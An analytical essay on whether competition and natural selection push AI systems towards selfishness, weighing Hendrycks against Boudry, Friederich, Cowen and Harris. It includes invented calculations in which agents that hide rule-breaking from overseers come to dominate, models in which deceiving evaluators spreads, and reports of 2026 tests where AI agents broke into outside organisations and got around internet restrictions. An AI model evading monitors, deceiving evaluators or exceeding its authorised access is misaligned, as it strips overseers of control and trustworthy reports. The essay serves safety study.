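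Drugs that replace sleep and devices that track runaways would let a slaveowner be crueller and still profit. Copying would remove the limit on reproduction, and the growing population would use up the spare resources. Alexander grants that the internet helps people organise, but worries about tools that make trade untraceable and therefore impossible to regulate. Coordination works only while the people coordinating have most of the force, and a superintelligence would have more than everyone else combined.

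The argument about workers is better supported than the one about propaganda. It requires only a cheap enough substitute for human labour, and it would hold even if machines had no desires. The argument about propaganda assumes that persuasion will improve faster than people's ability to resist it. Artir replies that false beliefs tend to lose in the long run, citing the decline of religion in rich countries and the failure of communism. Neither Artir's two examples nor Alexander's essay proves whether false beliefs generally win or lose.

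### What Alexander says about ems and Disneyland

Alexander writes that the process ends in one of two ways unless people make an extraordinary effort to prevent it. In the first, which he associates with Yudkowsky, a superintelligence turns everything into some worthless object, such as paper clips, because its makers gave it the wrong goal. In the second, emulated humans who can copy themselves and edit their own minds compete with one another. He calls this Hanson's nightmare and adds, "he doesn't call it a nightmare, but I think he's wrong".

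In this second future, emulations could remove even their desire for art, science, philosophy and love. Citing Bostrom's "Disneyland with no children", Alexander treats consciousness as the last thing that competitors might sacrifice. He doesn't expect the winners to set anything aside for the losers, not even one galaxy.

He had discussed the same future about two weeks earlier, on 13 July 2014, in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*. He writes there that he thinks Hanson is "crazy" for regarding it as not necessarily so bad, and that they have argued about it. He is fairly sure that Malthusian competition, combined with the power to edit minds, must remove everything that isn't as productive as possible, including love, family and hobbies. He suspects that Bostrom agrees and is even more worried, because Bostrom thinks consciousness might go too. But Alexander thinks a singleton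 is the most likely outcome.

Alexander's claim that competition must have this result is too strong, given Christiano's point that agents can postpone enjoyment without losing much. Alexander also gives emulations more control over their minds than Hanson does, who allows them only limited tweaks. The two therefore disagree partly about what the technology could do, and not only about whether the result would be bad.

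In the rest of the July post, Alexander looks for some hope. He reasons that if every agent in the economy always had to take the most productive action, its behaviour would be as regular as physics. Patterns might then form in this activity, as complicated shapes do in a computer simulation with simple rules. Some patterns might copy themselves, evolve and, after a very long time, become conscious, and these would be the missing children. They might later ruin themselves in the same way, or they might create a good singleton.

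Alexander warns readers that the post turns into "total crackpottery" and that the second half should have been science fiction. He doesn't explain why competition that had removed consciousness from the agents underneath would spare it in the larger patterns. But he would still regard the appearance of these new minds as a rescue, even though they wouldn't be human or even descend from humans in any ordinary way.

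### A gardener for the universe

Alexander considers whether a single society could protect itself by banning dangerous technology and controlling markets. He thinks this would fail because outsiders wouldn't follow its rules. The society would have to compete with them, lose to them, or spend more and more on defences.

A king with no rivals could avoid the trap because he would not have to sacrifice anything to stay ahead. But he might be a tyrant like Stalin. Real kings also depend on generals and officials, and Artir points out that they compete with other kings.

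Alexander concludes that the only way to save human values is to put a "Gardener" in control of the entire universe. He thinks superintelligent AI could make this possible. A machine better than people at designing machines could build an even better one, which could do the same, perhaps so quickly that one system got far ahead of everyone else. That system could then suppress all competition permanently. If it shared human values, people could live as they liked without having to be competitive.

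The fish farms can illustrate this on a small scale. Someone who owned more than 300 of them would use filters out of self-interest, because each filter costs $300 and saves $1 at every farm she owns. A single owner of the whole lake would therefore keep it clean. She would also decide who could fish there and what they were paid, so how people were treated would depend on her character.

The plan could fail if several AI systems improved at about the same rate, because none of them could suppress the others. Alexander says that people would then be "super-doomed". Artir notes that Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated whether one system could get far enough ahead to suppress the others. The plan could also fail if one system did get ahead but had the wrong values, which would lead to the paper-clip future that Alexander also fears. Bostrom had been more cautious in 2004, when he left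 open whether anyone should support creating a singleton.

Alexander is clearly warning against competition as well as describing it. The philosopher Nick Land wanted societies to stop resisting what nature rewards, and Alexander criticises him for being eager to release forces that would destroy everyone. But Alexander also calls himself a transhumanist, and he wants rule by "humans, or something that respects humans, or at least gets along with humans". This position is more protective of living people than the one in Bostrom's paper, but it doesn't require them to stay in charge.

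### Cooperation among people who are mostly selfish

Artir thinks Alexander's pessimism comes from assuming that people are completely selfish, and that assuming they are 95 percent selfish would be enough to change his conclusion. People who care about each other, or who expect to meet again, often cooperate where simple models predict they won't. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. Artir cites an experiment in which real prisoners who played this game often cooperated.

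Alexander also imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must kill anyone who refuses or complains. Everyone hates the rules, but no one dares to break them. Artir replies that someone would eventually complain at a family dinner. Her relatives would agree with her rather than kill her, then talk to friends they trusted, and the rules would gradually collapse. This is a good reply where people can trust their friends and relatives, though a regime with enough informers might prevent those conversations.

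But a little concern for others isn't enough to save the lake. A farmer who disconnects her filter gains $299 and costs her neighbours $999 in total. Concern alone would stop her only if she valued each dollar of theirs at about 30 cents or more of her own. If she valued it at 5 cents, which is one way to read Artir's 95 percent, she would count their losses as only about $50 and would still disconnect.

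Artir's solution is a contract that takes effect only if all thousand farmers sign it. A farmer no longer gains by waiting for the others to sign, because if one signature is missing there is no contract and everyone earns nothing. Once the contract is in force, a court fines anyone who disconnects. The fine has to exceed $299, or only about $250 for a farmer who also has that $50 worth of concern for her neighbours, so a little unselfishness helps, but most of the deterrent still has to come from the court.

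One farmer could still refuse to sign unless the others paid him. If he demanded $100 a month from each of them, he would make $100,600 and they would make $600 each. The farms' total profit would be the same $700,000 as in a fair agreement, so Artir treats this as a question of who has the right to pollute, which courts would have to settle. But if many farmers made such demands at once, the total could easily be more than the others would pay, and no one would get a contract.

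Alexander wouldn't object to the contract, since it is an agreement with enforcement. He and Artir disagree about whether enforcement ultimately has to come from one supreme power. Artir thinks many overlapping institutions, including courts, associations and groups that own a resource in common, could provide it if people cared enough to keep them going.

### The historical record

There is good evidence that people sometimes manage this. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can look after shared resources without using them up. *The catch* (2025), in The Ecologist, describes students in Vienna learning from a game based on her work how careful management can keep a common resource from running out. A reader of Artir's reply brought up the fishery at Port Lameron Harbour, where local fishers claim eleven miles of coast and defend it against outsiders. The reader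 rightly called this coercion. The example also suggests that such communities depend on being able to see newcomers and keep them out.

Artir gives larger examples. If governments always had to compete for business by cutting taxes and rules, every country would by now resemble Hong Kong, but most don't. Studies of pollution control have not found a general race to the bottom. Some countries have no army.

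Alexander suggests that slavery in the American South was probably inefficient, which would make its cruelty an exception to what competition rewards. Artir replies that it was efficient, citing the economic historian Robert Fogel. If Fogel is right, physical limits did less to restrain cruelty than Alexander supposed. But it would also mean that people ended a profitable practice because they thought it was wrong, which would support Artir's larger argument.

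The escape from Malthusian poverty is much weaker evidence. As Artir admits, nobody solved that problem on purpose. Output grew explosively after the Industrial Revolution, and people later chose to have smaller families.

### What copying and AI would change

Alexander's argument about technology suggests a reply to all these examples: emulation or advanced AI would remove the conditions that made the escapes possible. The reply clearly succeeds for Malthusian poverty, because small families can't hold back a population that grows by copying.

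It is also fairly strong against examples that depended on ordinary people having power. A factory owner has to take workers seriously if they can strike, and a government has to do the same for citizens if it needs their taxes and military service. Once machines can do all that work, owners and governments can ignore people with much less risk. Fishers who can turn away a strange boat might be unable to turn away ten thousand copies of a rival.

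Cooperation might survive selection, which can favour agents who keep agreements and punish cheats. Shulman expected related emulations to cooperate far more closely than people do. But agents who cooperate protect only what they want. The fish farmers' contract saves the lake because all of them still profit from clean water. If selection had already produced emulations with no interest in music or friendship, they might honour all their contracts without protecting either.

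Artir answers that laws could constrain emulations just as they constrain people, and that engineers might design a superintelligence to respect rights, which would be "hard, but doable". Yet Artir ends the essay by listing emulations and badly designed superintelligence among the problems nobody knows how to solve. The argument is therefore a good one, but mainly against despair about the present. It gives much less reason for confidence about the futures that Bostrom and Alexander feared.

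But the reply doesn't prove that only a gardener could help. Even if the old restraints weakened, people might create new ones, especially if they acted early. A court that existed before Steve's family started buying farms could fine them while most farmers still wanted it to. If the other farmers waited until Steve's grandchildren owned the whole lake, they would be too late, because the grandchildren would choose the judges. Similarly, people could make rules about copying minds before anyone could copy one, while humans still ran the courts and owned the hardware.

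## Whether natural selection applies to AI systems

The futures that Bostrom and Alexander feared depend mostly on brain emulations, which nobody can build yet. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition already shapes ordinary AI systems in a similar way. He claimed that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce *selfish* behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own kind at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, because selection might favour AI systems that treat people well.

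### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin listed what a population needs to evolve by natural selection. Its members must differ from one another (variation), later members must tend to resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to things that aren't alive. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Early ones could show little more than simple pages. Later ones added video, tabs and pop-up blockers, and users moved to whichever worked best. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as the rival browser Chrome.

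Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because many of them will exist at once. He thinks this is more likely than one system suddenly outpacing all the others, which is how Alexander's gardener would come to power. Armies, companies and individuals want different things from AI, so developers have reason to supply different systems. Variety also helps because a group of different models usually makes fewer mistakes than any one of them, and it is less likely to fail all at once, which is why farmers plant several kinds of seed.

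Retention is easy for software, since developers can copy it exactly. They also make new models by adjusting old ones, and they imitate whatever works for their rivals. Even a model trained from scratch usually inherits the architecture, data and training environments that suited earlier models, so inheritance doesn't require an identifiable parent. Hendrycks thinks AI designs can pass from one generation to the next without anything like a chromosome, as ideas do.

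AI systems will differ in fitness because people will copy, imitate or keep some of them more than others. Accuracy and low cost should help a system spread, but seeming accurate might help as well. When people reward a model for answers they believe to be true, they also reward it for repeating their own mistakes. Being hard to remove could also help, since a company is more likely to keep a system it relies on for most of its daily operations than one it can easily switch off.

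Many things meet these conditions, so meeting them is little evidence of danger. Hendrycks includes languages, musical genres and car designs, and he accepts that most evolving things pose no threat to humanity. A car design, for example, can't act on its own. For him, the remaining question is how intense selection will be. It will be intense if AI systems change quickly, if there are many different ones, and if companies or countries compete hard. AI systems could evolve far faster than humans, because several of their generations might fit into a few minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

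### Has competition already made AI less safe?

Hendrycks argues from the history of AI that the fittest systems have had fewer and fewer safety properties. Researchers used to talk about "designing" AI systems and now talk about "steering" them. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. The later program AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself. It became much stronger and could also learn Go, but nobody could tell from its code why it chose a move. Large language models then learned arithmetic and programming from text without anyone teaching them. They also learned dangerous information, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had gotten it to explain how to build a bomb.

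This history shows that developers gave up transparency for better performance. It is weaker evidence that competition made them do it, because deep learning could do things hand-written rules couldn't, and a developer with no rivals would probably have adopted it too. Deep Blue was also safe largely because it could only play chess.

The argument about armies depends more directly on rivalry, though Hendrycks presents it as a hypothetical case. Commanders expect a 10 percent chance of losing control if they give AI systems more power over weapons, but they expect certain defeat if they refuse and their enemy goes ahead. They may decide to take the risk, although both sides would be safer if neither did. This is a multipolar trap like the one facing the fish farmers.

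*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, restates the argument and adds cases from business. When Microsoft launched an AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive announced that a race had begun, and within weeks the company's chatbot had threatened users. Under pressure from foreign carmakers, Ford developed the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Hurrying to match Airbus, Boeing inadequately tested a new flight control system, and two crashes killed 346 people.

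Hendrycks and his colleagues also describe how AI companies changed. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 but adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money. Some of its safety-focused employees later left to found Anthropic, which came to believe it had to sell products too. The *Overview* argues that the values of people at such companies "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

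The business cases are better evidence than the history of chess programs, because Ford and Boeing were rushing to keep up with specific rivals. But these cases show only that competition can erode safety. A jury held Ford liable for the Pinto deaths, and such penalties give companies a reason to be careful.

### Working out which pressure is stronger

The *Price equation*, published by the geneticist George Price in 1970, shows how pressures in opposite directions combine. Hendrycks uses it to justify Lewontin's conditions. It can be written as:

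Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + E[z′ − z]

Here z is a trait, z̄ is its average across the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round of copying to the next. An agent's fitness is f, and the population average is f̄. The covariance term measures selection, and it is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The other term measures changes during copying. It is the average difference between a copy's trait, z′, and the original's, weighted by the number of copies each original leaves. If copying is perfect, this term is zero.

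Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of AI agents have weak constraints. They might avoid getting caught when they break the law, for instance, while the other agents never break it. In each round, an agent with weak constraints leaves 1.10 copies on average and any other agent leaves 1.00. Let z be 1 for agents with weak constraints and 0 for the rest, so that z̄ is the share of agents with weak constraints. In the first round, the average fitness is 1.01 and the covariance term is 0.009/1.01, or about 0.9 percentage points. The share rises from 10 to 10.9 percent after one round and passes half after 24.

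If human overseers find and remove a tenth of the agents with weak constraints in every round, those agents' fitness falls to 1.10 × 0.9 = 0.99. This is below the other agents' 1.00, so their share declines, but it takes 75 rounds to drop below 5 percent. If the overseers caught only 8 percent per round, the agents with weak constraints would still become the majority, though only after 185 rounds.

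Both sides could accept this arithmetic. They disagree about which pressure is stronger, and the example shows that a small difference in how well people monitor AI systems could reverse the long-run result.

Overseers could also retrain agents without removing any. If they gave strict constraints to a tenth of the new copies of agents with weak constraints, selection would still add 0.9 percentage points to the share of agents with weak constraints in the first round, but the copying term would subtract 1.1, so the share would fall to 9.8 percent.

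These calculations assume that all the agents with weak constraints are equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that one in a hundred of them hides its behaviour so well that the overseers never find it. These hidden agents start as 0.1 percent of the population and keep their fitness of 1.10. The total share of agents with weak constraints would fall for 22 rounds, and the overseers might think they had solved the problem, but the hidden agents would be the majority after 72 rounds.

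### Boudry and Friederich's argument from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this gives much reason to expect selfish ones. They point out that dogs meet the conditions too. Dogs differ, they inherit their parents' traits, and some have more puppies than others. Yet most breeds are friendly to people, because breeders stop aggressive dogs from reproducing. This is *domestication*, in which a chooser with foresight steers selection towards the traits it wants, such as docility.

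Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are clearly domesticated, because people, rather than the models themselves, decide which models to build, release and withdraw. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training a single model to the development of one organism. The later choices of developers, customers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban are more like natural selection.

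Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework of *Darwinian spaces* to explain how selection comes in degrees. The framework places a population along several dimensions, such as how accurately its members are copied, how smoothly fitness changes when a design changes slightly, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Some populations are only marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. For example, most computer viruses copy themselves but don't mutate, and successful empires expand without having offspring.

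AI systems differ from typical evolving organisms in several ways. Developers borrow ideas from their rivals, so the lines of descent mix. They can replace much of a design at once, whereas biological evolution works mostly through small changes. They can also foresee some of the effects of what they do, which Boudry and Friederich consider the most important difference.

Borrowing and large changes make AI evolution harder to predict, but they don't necessarily protect anyone. Hendrycks mentions companies that copied TikTok's addictive short videos. A harmful feature can spread faster when rivals copy it than when only one company's products inherit it. The objection therefore depends mainly on foresight. If people can tell which traits an AI system has and are free to reject the bad ones, selection should benefit them.

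Hendrycks anticipates this objection in an appendix to his paper. He argues that companies select the AI systems that keep them competitive, which may not be the ones they would ideally like, so he sees little use in distinguishing artificial selection from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that the two kinds of selection favor very different traits. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection to include domestication, then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection.

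Boudry and Friederich are right about the definition, but Hendrycks's point about pressure still holds. A breeder might prefer gentle dogs and control every mating, yet still have to breed fierce ones to stay in business if her customers will buy only the fiercest guard dogs they can find. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". An army could keep full control over the reproduction of its AI weapons and select the deadliest ones.

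### What customers and regulators reward

How careful breeders can be depends on what their customers want and what the law requires. Boudry and Friederich argue that competition has sometimes made dangerous technology safer. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures were discovered and led to expensive legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, although some critics predicted that competition would erode its safety.

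Hendrycks also cites aviation as a success, but he credits regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration must approve new aircraft before they enter service, and deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in twenty years. He warns that aviation's rules followed fatal accidents and argues that rules for AI should come before AI causes fatal accidents.

Market competition should do more to prevent AI failures that hurt the customer than those that hurt other people. A company has an obvious reason to care whether its own AI assistant will delete its files, just as passengers care whether their plane will crash. When an AI system helps a criminal attack somebody else, the failure is more like the fish farmers' pollution, which almost entirely harmed each farmer's neighbours.

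*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this idea some support. Participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. They made fewer unsafe choices when the private risk was set at its highest level, and an evolutionary model fitted to the results reproduced the direction of this effect. A simple game can't show how large the effect would be in real companies, but the results suggest that competition and personal risk can push developers in opposite directions.

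Boudry and Friederich concede that regulating AI may be harder than regulating planes or reactors. Reactor inspectors can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in many ways, and its developers may not understand how it works. They answer that farmers and breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA, although they sometimes produced bad crops, including poisonous varieties of potato. They conclude that poor understanding makes AI more dangerous but doesn't make selection blind.

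That is a fair reply to the claim that humans have no control at all, but a breeder can select against a trait only if she can observe it or something correlated with it. In the worked example, overseers with a poor understanding would catch fewer agents, and the result could change once they caught less than about 9 percent per round.

### What would count as going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AI systems reproduced without human supervision and competed for computing power and money, selection could produce systems that sought dominance and resisted being switched off. They compare this to domestic animals that escape, breed freely and go feral. In *The Selfish Machine*, a post about their paper, Boudry (2025) says he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously than before. Friederich worries about them less than he did but still worries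 about other dangers from AI.

Boudry and Friederich think that even AI systems that had escaped human control would probably plan their own successors, much as human engineers do, instead of evolving blindly. This is a good reason to doubt that textbook natural selection would return, but it offers people little comfort, because selection would then work like domestication, with AI systems choosing which traits to favour.

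In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments that no one controls. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their main recommendation is to keep the reproduction of AI systems under complete, centralised human control. Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that evolution alone doesn't make AI systems selfish or dangerous, and that the three researchers seem to agree.

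These writers therefore disagree less about principle than their titles suggest. All of them would consider it dangerous to let advanced AI systems reproduce without human control. They differ over how likely this is to happen, and Hendrycks also expects serious harm while people are still nominally in control.

### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen was frustrated that Hendrycks had drawn such a strong conclusion from a verbal argument. In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he notes that Hendrycks puts the probability of doom above 80 percent. Evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, so Cowen asks why Hendrycks didn't build one.

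Cowen wanted any such model to assume that people will, at least for a while, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. He doubts that many people want ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to assume that people can give AI systems contracts, as employers do with workers they can't watch all day. In standard economic theory, a contract that ties pay to results can sometimes get the best possible work from an employee who doesn't mind risk. One who dislikes risk will shirk somewhat but usually still do a fair amount of work.

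It was reasonable to ask for a model, since the worked example gives opposite results depending on whether overseers catch 8 percent or 10 percent of the agents they look for. But the assumption that people copy what pleases them isn't as reassuring as Cowen suggests, because Hendrycks had already listed both being useful to the customer and merely appearing useful among the traits that help an AI system spread.

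The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris tests part of this in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which models AI programs that design their own successors. People can't control what a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power its successors get. People therefore determine fitness in the model, much as Cowen wanted.

Under Fisher's fundamental theorem in biology, average fitness can't fall if fitnesses are fixed and copying is perfect. In the worked example, average fitness rises from 1.0100 to 1.0109 in the first round. The theorem doesn't cover Harris's programs, whose successors may be completely different from them. He shows that their average fitness could fall from one generation to the next and even approach zero.

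A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. Harris measures this with the *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which the lineage grows per generation over a very long time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one program has a fitness of 1.2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 0.9, while another has a fitness of 1.0 and its descendants have 1.05. After three generations, the second lineage is larger. A developer who always chose the best current program could therefore pick one whose descendants do badly.

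This supports Boudry and Friederich's warning that ordinary evolutionary reasoning may fail when designs change in large leaps. But Harris also gives conditions under which that reasoning holds. If fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, the population will concentrate at the highest fitness it can reach. These conditions seem plausible for software, which is easy to copy exactly, but programs that design their successors are not guaranteed to meet them.

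Harris's more worrying result is that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, selection will favour both ability and deception. The AI systems that please people most could then do so partly by misleading them.

This also weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's replies. They argue that an AI system would have to be selfish before it could hide its selfishness from its developers, so deception can't explain how selfishness begins. But in Harris's model, misleading traits will spread if evaluators overrate the programs that have them and give those programs more computing power, even if no program intends to mislead anyone.

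Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. This should help with tasks such as proving theorems, where a computer can check the answer. It would be less useful for choosing an honest adviser or a considerate carer, because no one has an objective test for those qualities. His model also leaves out AI systems that change their behaviour in response to what people do, so it can't show whether Cowen's contracts would work.

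*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) comes closer to what Cowen asked for, because in its model humans and AI systems affect each other's reproduction. The paper emphasizes failures that affect many copies at once. Copies in the same lineage share weights, the numbers that store what an AI system has learned, and often share infrastructure, so a problem with either can affect all of them.

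In a final invented example, agents with weak constraints multiply by 1.10 in nine rounds out of ten. In the tenth, people discover what these agents have been doing and shut down enough of them to multiply their numbers by 0.4. Their average growth factor is 1.03, higher than the 1.00 of agents with strict constraints. But after ten rounds their numbers have been multiplied by 1.1⁹ × 0.4, or about 0.94, while the numbers of agents with strict constraints haven't changed. An occasional crackdown can therefore stop agents with weak constraints from outgrowing the others if it reaches most copies at once. If it reaches only a few, the agents with weak constraints will outgrow the others.

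### How AI companies behaved in 2026

Models can help identify the important pressures, but they can't be used to measure how strong those pressures are in real companies. Hendrycks's argument implies that a company that wants to be careful will eventually be unable to do so and stay competitive. Events in 2026 provide evidence for and against this implication.

The best evidence for his view comes from Anthropic. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in its new policy of February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is like a fish farmer agreeing to pay for a filter only if it doesn't put her behind her neighbours. The change is stronger evidence because Anthropic's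 founders had left OpenAI to concentrate more on safety.

Several months later, however, both companies slowed down. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after discovering that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

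OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits during internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The decision is a good example of what Boudry and Friederich mean by domestication, since the developer found an undesirable trait and chose not to release the model.

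These decisions count against the claim that safety values "do not stand a chance". They are weaker evidence that companies will stay careful when caution becomes expensive. The early pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest training run. The companies were also responding to incidents that could bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Their caution fits the experiment in which people made safer choices when they faced more of the risk themselves, but it doesn't show what companies would do if the harm fell on others and nobody could trace it back to them.

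The pauses are also too recent to show whether selection among companies will work against restraint. A company can respond to an incident within days, but a cautious company might take years to lose its customers and investors to a less cautious one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, an industry-wide agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries, according to the news agency ANI's summary in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

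Evaluators may disadvantage a company much less than slowing down would, so this promise doesn't show that either company would accept a large disadvantage. Amodei's other proposals depend on rivals and governments joining in. His essay is evidence that the head of a leading AI company opposes an unrestrained race, but it also suggests that he shares some of Hendrycks's doubts about what one company can do alone. Hendrycks had also urged companies and countries to reduce the pressure to compete by cooperating.

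At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed an agreement with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The agreement is voluntary and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), a weakness it shares with the fish farmers' original pact.

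## Whether selection would make AI systems selfish towards people

Hendrycks and his critics disagree about his second claim, that selection tends to produce selfish AI systems, partly because they mean different things by "selfish".

### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks uses "selfish" roughly as biologists do. Whatever its motives, an organism behaves selfishly if it helps its own information spread, often at the expense of others, and altruistically if it helps others' information spread at a cost to its own. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers then mate again sooner, and such killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. Lions know nothing about genes, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would still soon disappear. For an AI system, the relevant information would be its code, its weights or its general design.

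A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but her act is selfish at the level of her genes, which survive in the relatives she protects. Hendrycks often uses the second sense, so he calls AI systems selfish even if they make sacrifices for one another, as long as they make none for people.

The hardest case for Hendrycks's definition is his own example of an AI system that automates a task and leaves many people jobless. He calls this selfish behaviour even if the system doesn't know what a human being is. Suppose an insurer replaces 200 clerks with a program, and other insurers buy the program because it saves money. The program has spread and the clerks have lost their wages, but Hendrycks says his definition concerns the spread of information, not wellbeing. Losing a job doesn't necessarily reduce the number of children the clerks have or the influence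 of their ideas, so the example fits only if people's place in the economy counts as something they propagate. Power looms also put weavers out of work as they spread from mill to mill, so a technology can do this without any tendency to deceive its owners.

Boudry and Friederich make a similar objection using cocker spaniels. We already know that the dogs have floppy ears because breeders like them. Saying that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by producing irresistible ears isn't strictly wrong, but it explains nothing more. Boudry and Friederich would call an advanced AI system "selfish" if its unconditional goals included its own survival, and perhaps its reproduction, whatever its designers want. The insurers' program has no such goal.

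Hendrycks concedes in an appendix that selfishness in his sense doesn't have to involve seeking power or preserving oneself. Elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where they have no predators, and an animal may die to save its relatives. He therefore needs a separate argument that harmful traits help AI systems spread. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) calls self-preservation, deception and power-seeking "instrumentally useful for information propagation". An agent willing to break the law when nobody is watching can do everything a law-abiding agent can do, and more.

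Those additional options are valuable only if the gains from using them exceed the losses from getting caught. Volkswagen sold cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road. This helped sell the cars, but it cost the company billions of dollars after regulators found out. As in Harris's model, weak checks can let deception spread even when the product itself has no selfish goals. Calling the product selfish doesn't show how weak the checks are, which has to be established for each market.

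### Would cooperation extend to people?

Natural selection has also produced a lot of cooperation. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for neighbours that failed to feed. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms behind such behaviour would mostly lead AI systems to cooperate with one another and exclude people.

In *direct reciprocity*, one individual helps another because it expects a favour in return. Suppose that helping a person takes 1 unit of an AI system's computing time and that a returned favour is worth 5 units. The system benefits from helping if people return more than one favour in five. If people become so much less capable than AI systems that their favours are worth only half a unit, the system loses by helping, even if people return every favour. Hendrycks expects this to happen, and points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens.

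The best objection, from the economics of trade, is that trade can continue even when one side is better at everything. An AI system that earns $1,000 an hour designing chips would lose about $17 by spending a minute checking a form, so it would gain by paying a person $10 to check it, even if she took an hour. But if computing becomes so cheap that a minute costs ten cents, the system won't pay her more than ten cents for that hour, so reciprocity might survive without giving people enough to live on.

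For now, people decide which AI systems to copy, so they can also offer those systems something much more valuable than labour. A system that pleases its users gets copied more in return, as in domestication. This exchange lasts only while people control the copying.

*Indirect reciprocity* works through reputation. An AI system that cheated people might lose the trust of other AI systems, and that risk would give it a reason to behave well even towards people who could do nothing for it. But reputations can be selective. Lenders, for example, don't trust a farmer less for sending cattle to slaughter. Reputation would protect people only if other AI systems, or people with power over them, cared how people were treated.

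*Kin selection* favours help for relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the condition as:

r > c/b

Here c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the gene for helping. It is one half for full siblings, so a gene for helping a sibling can spread if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but the correct version supports his conclusion. Exact copies of an AI system have a relatedness of 1 and should help each other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Relatedness between an AI system and a person is about zero, so no benefit to the person would be large enough for selection to favor helping them.

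Hendrycks adds that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and we would not want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. But two human strangers share nearly all their DNA and still have a relatedness close to zero under Hamilton's rule, which doesn't measure overall resemblance. AI systems from rival companies might likewise be no more related to each other, in Hamilton's sense, than to us. Kin selection is a reason to expect copies to favour their own lineage, but not a reason to expect all AI systems to unite against humanity. A lack of kinship also doesn't in itself create hostility, since dogs and their owners are unrelated and usually get along.

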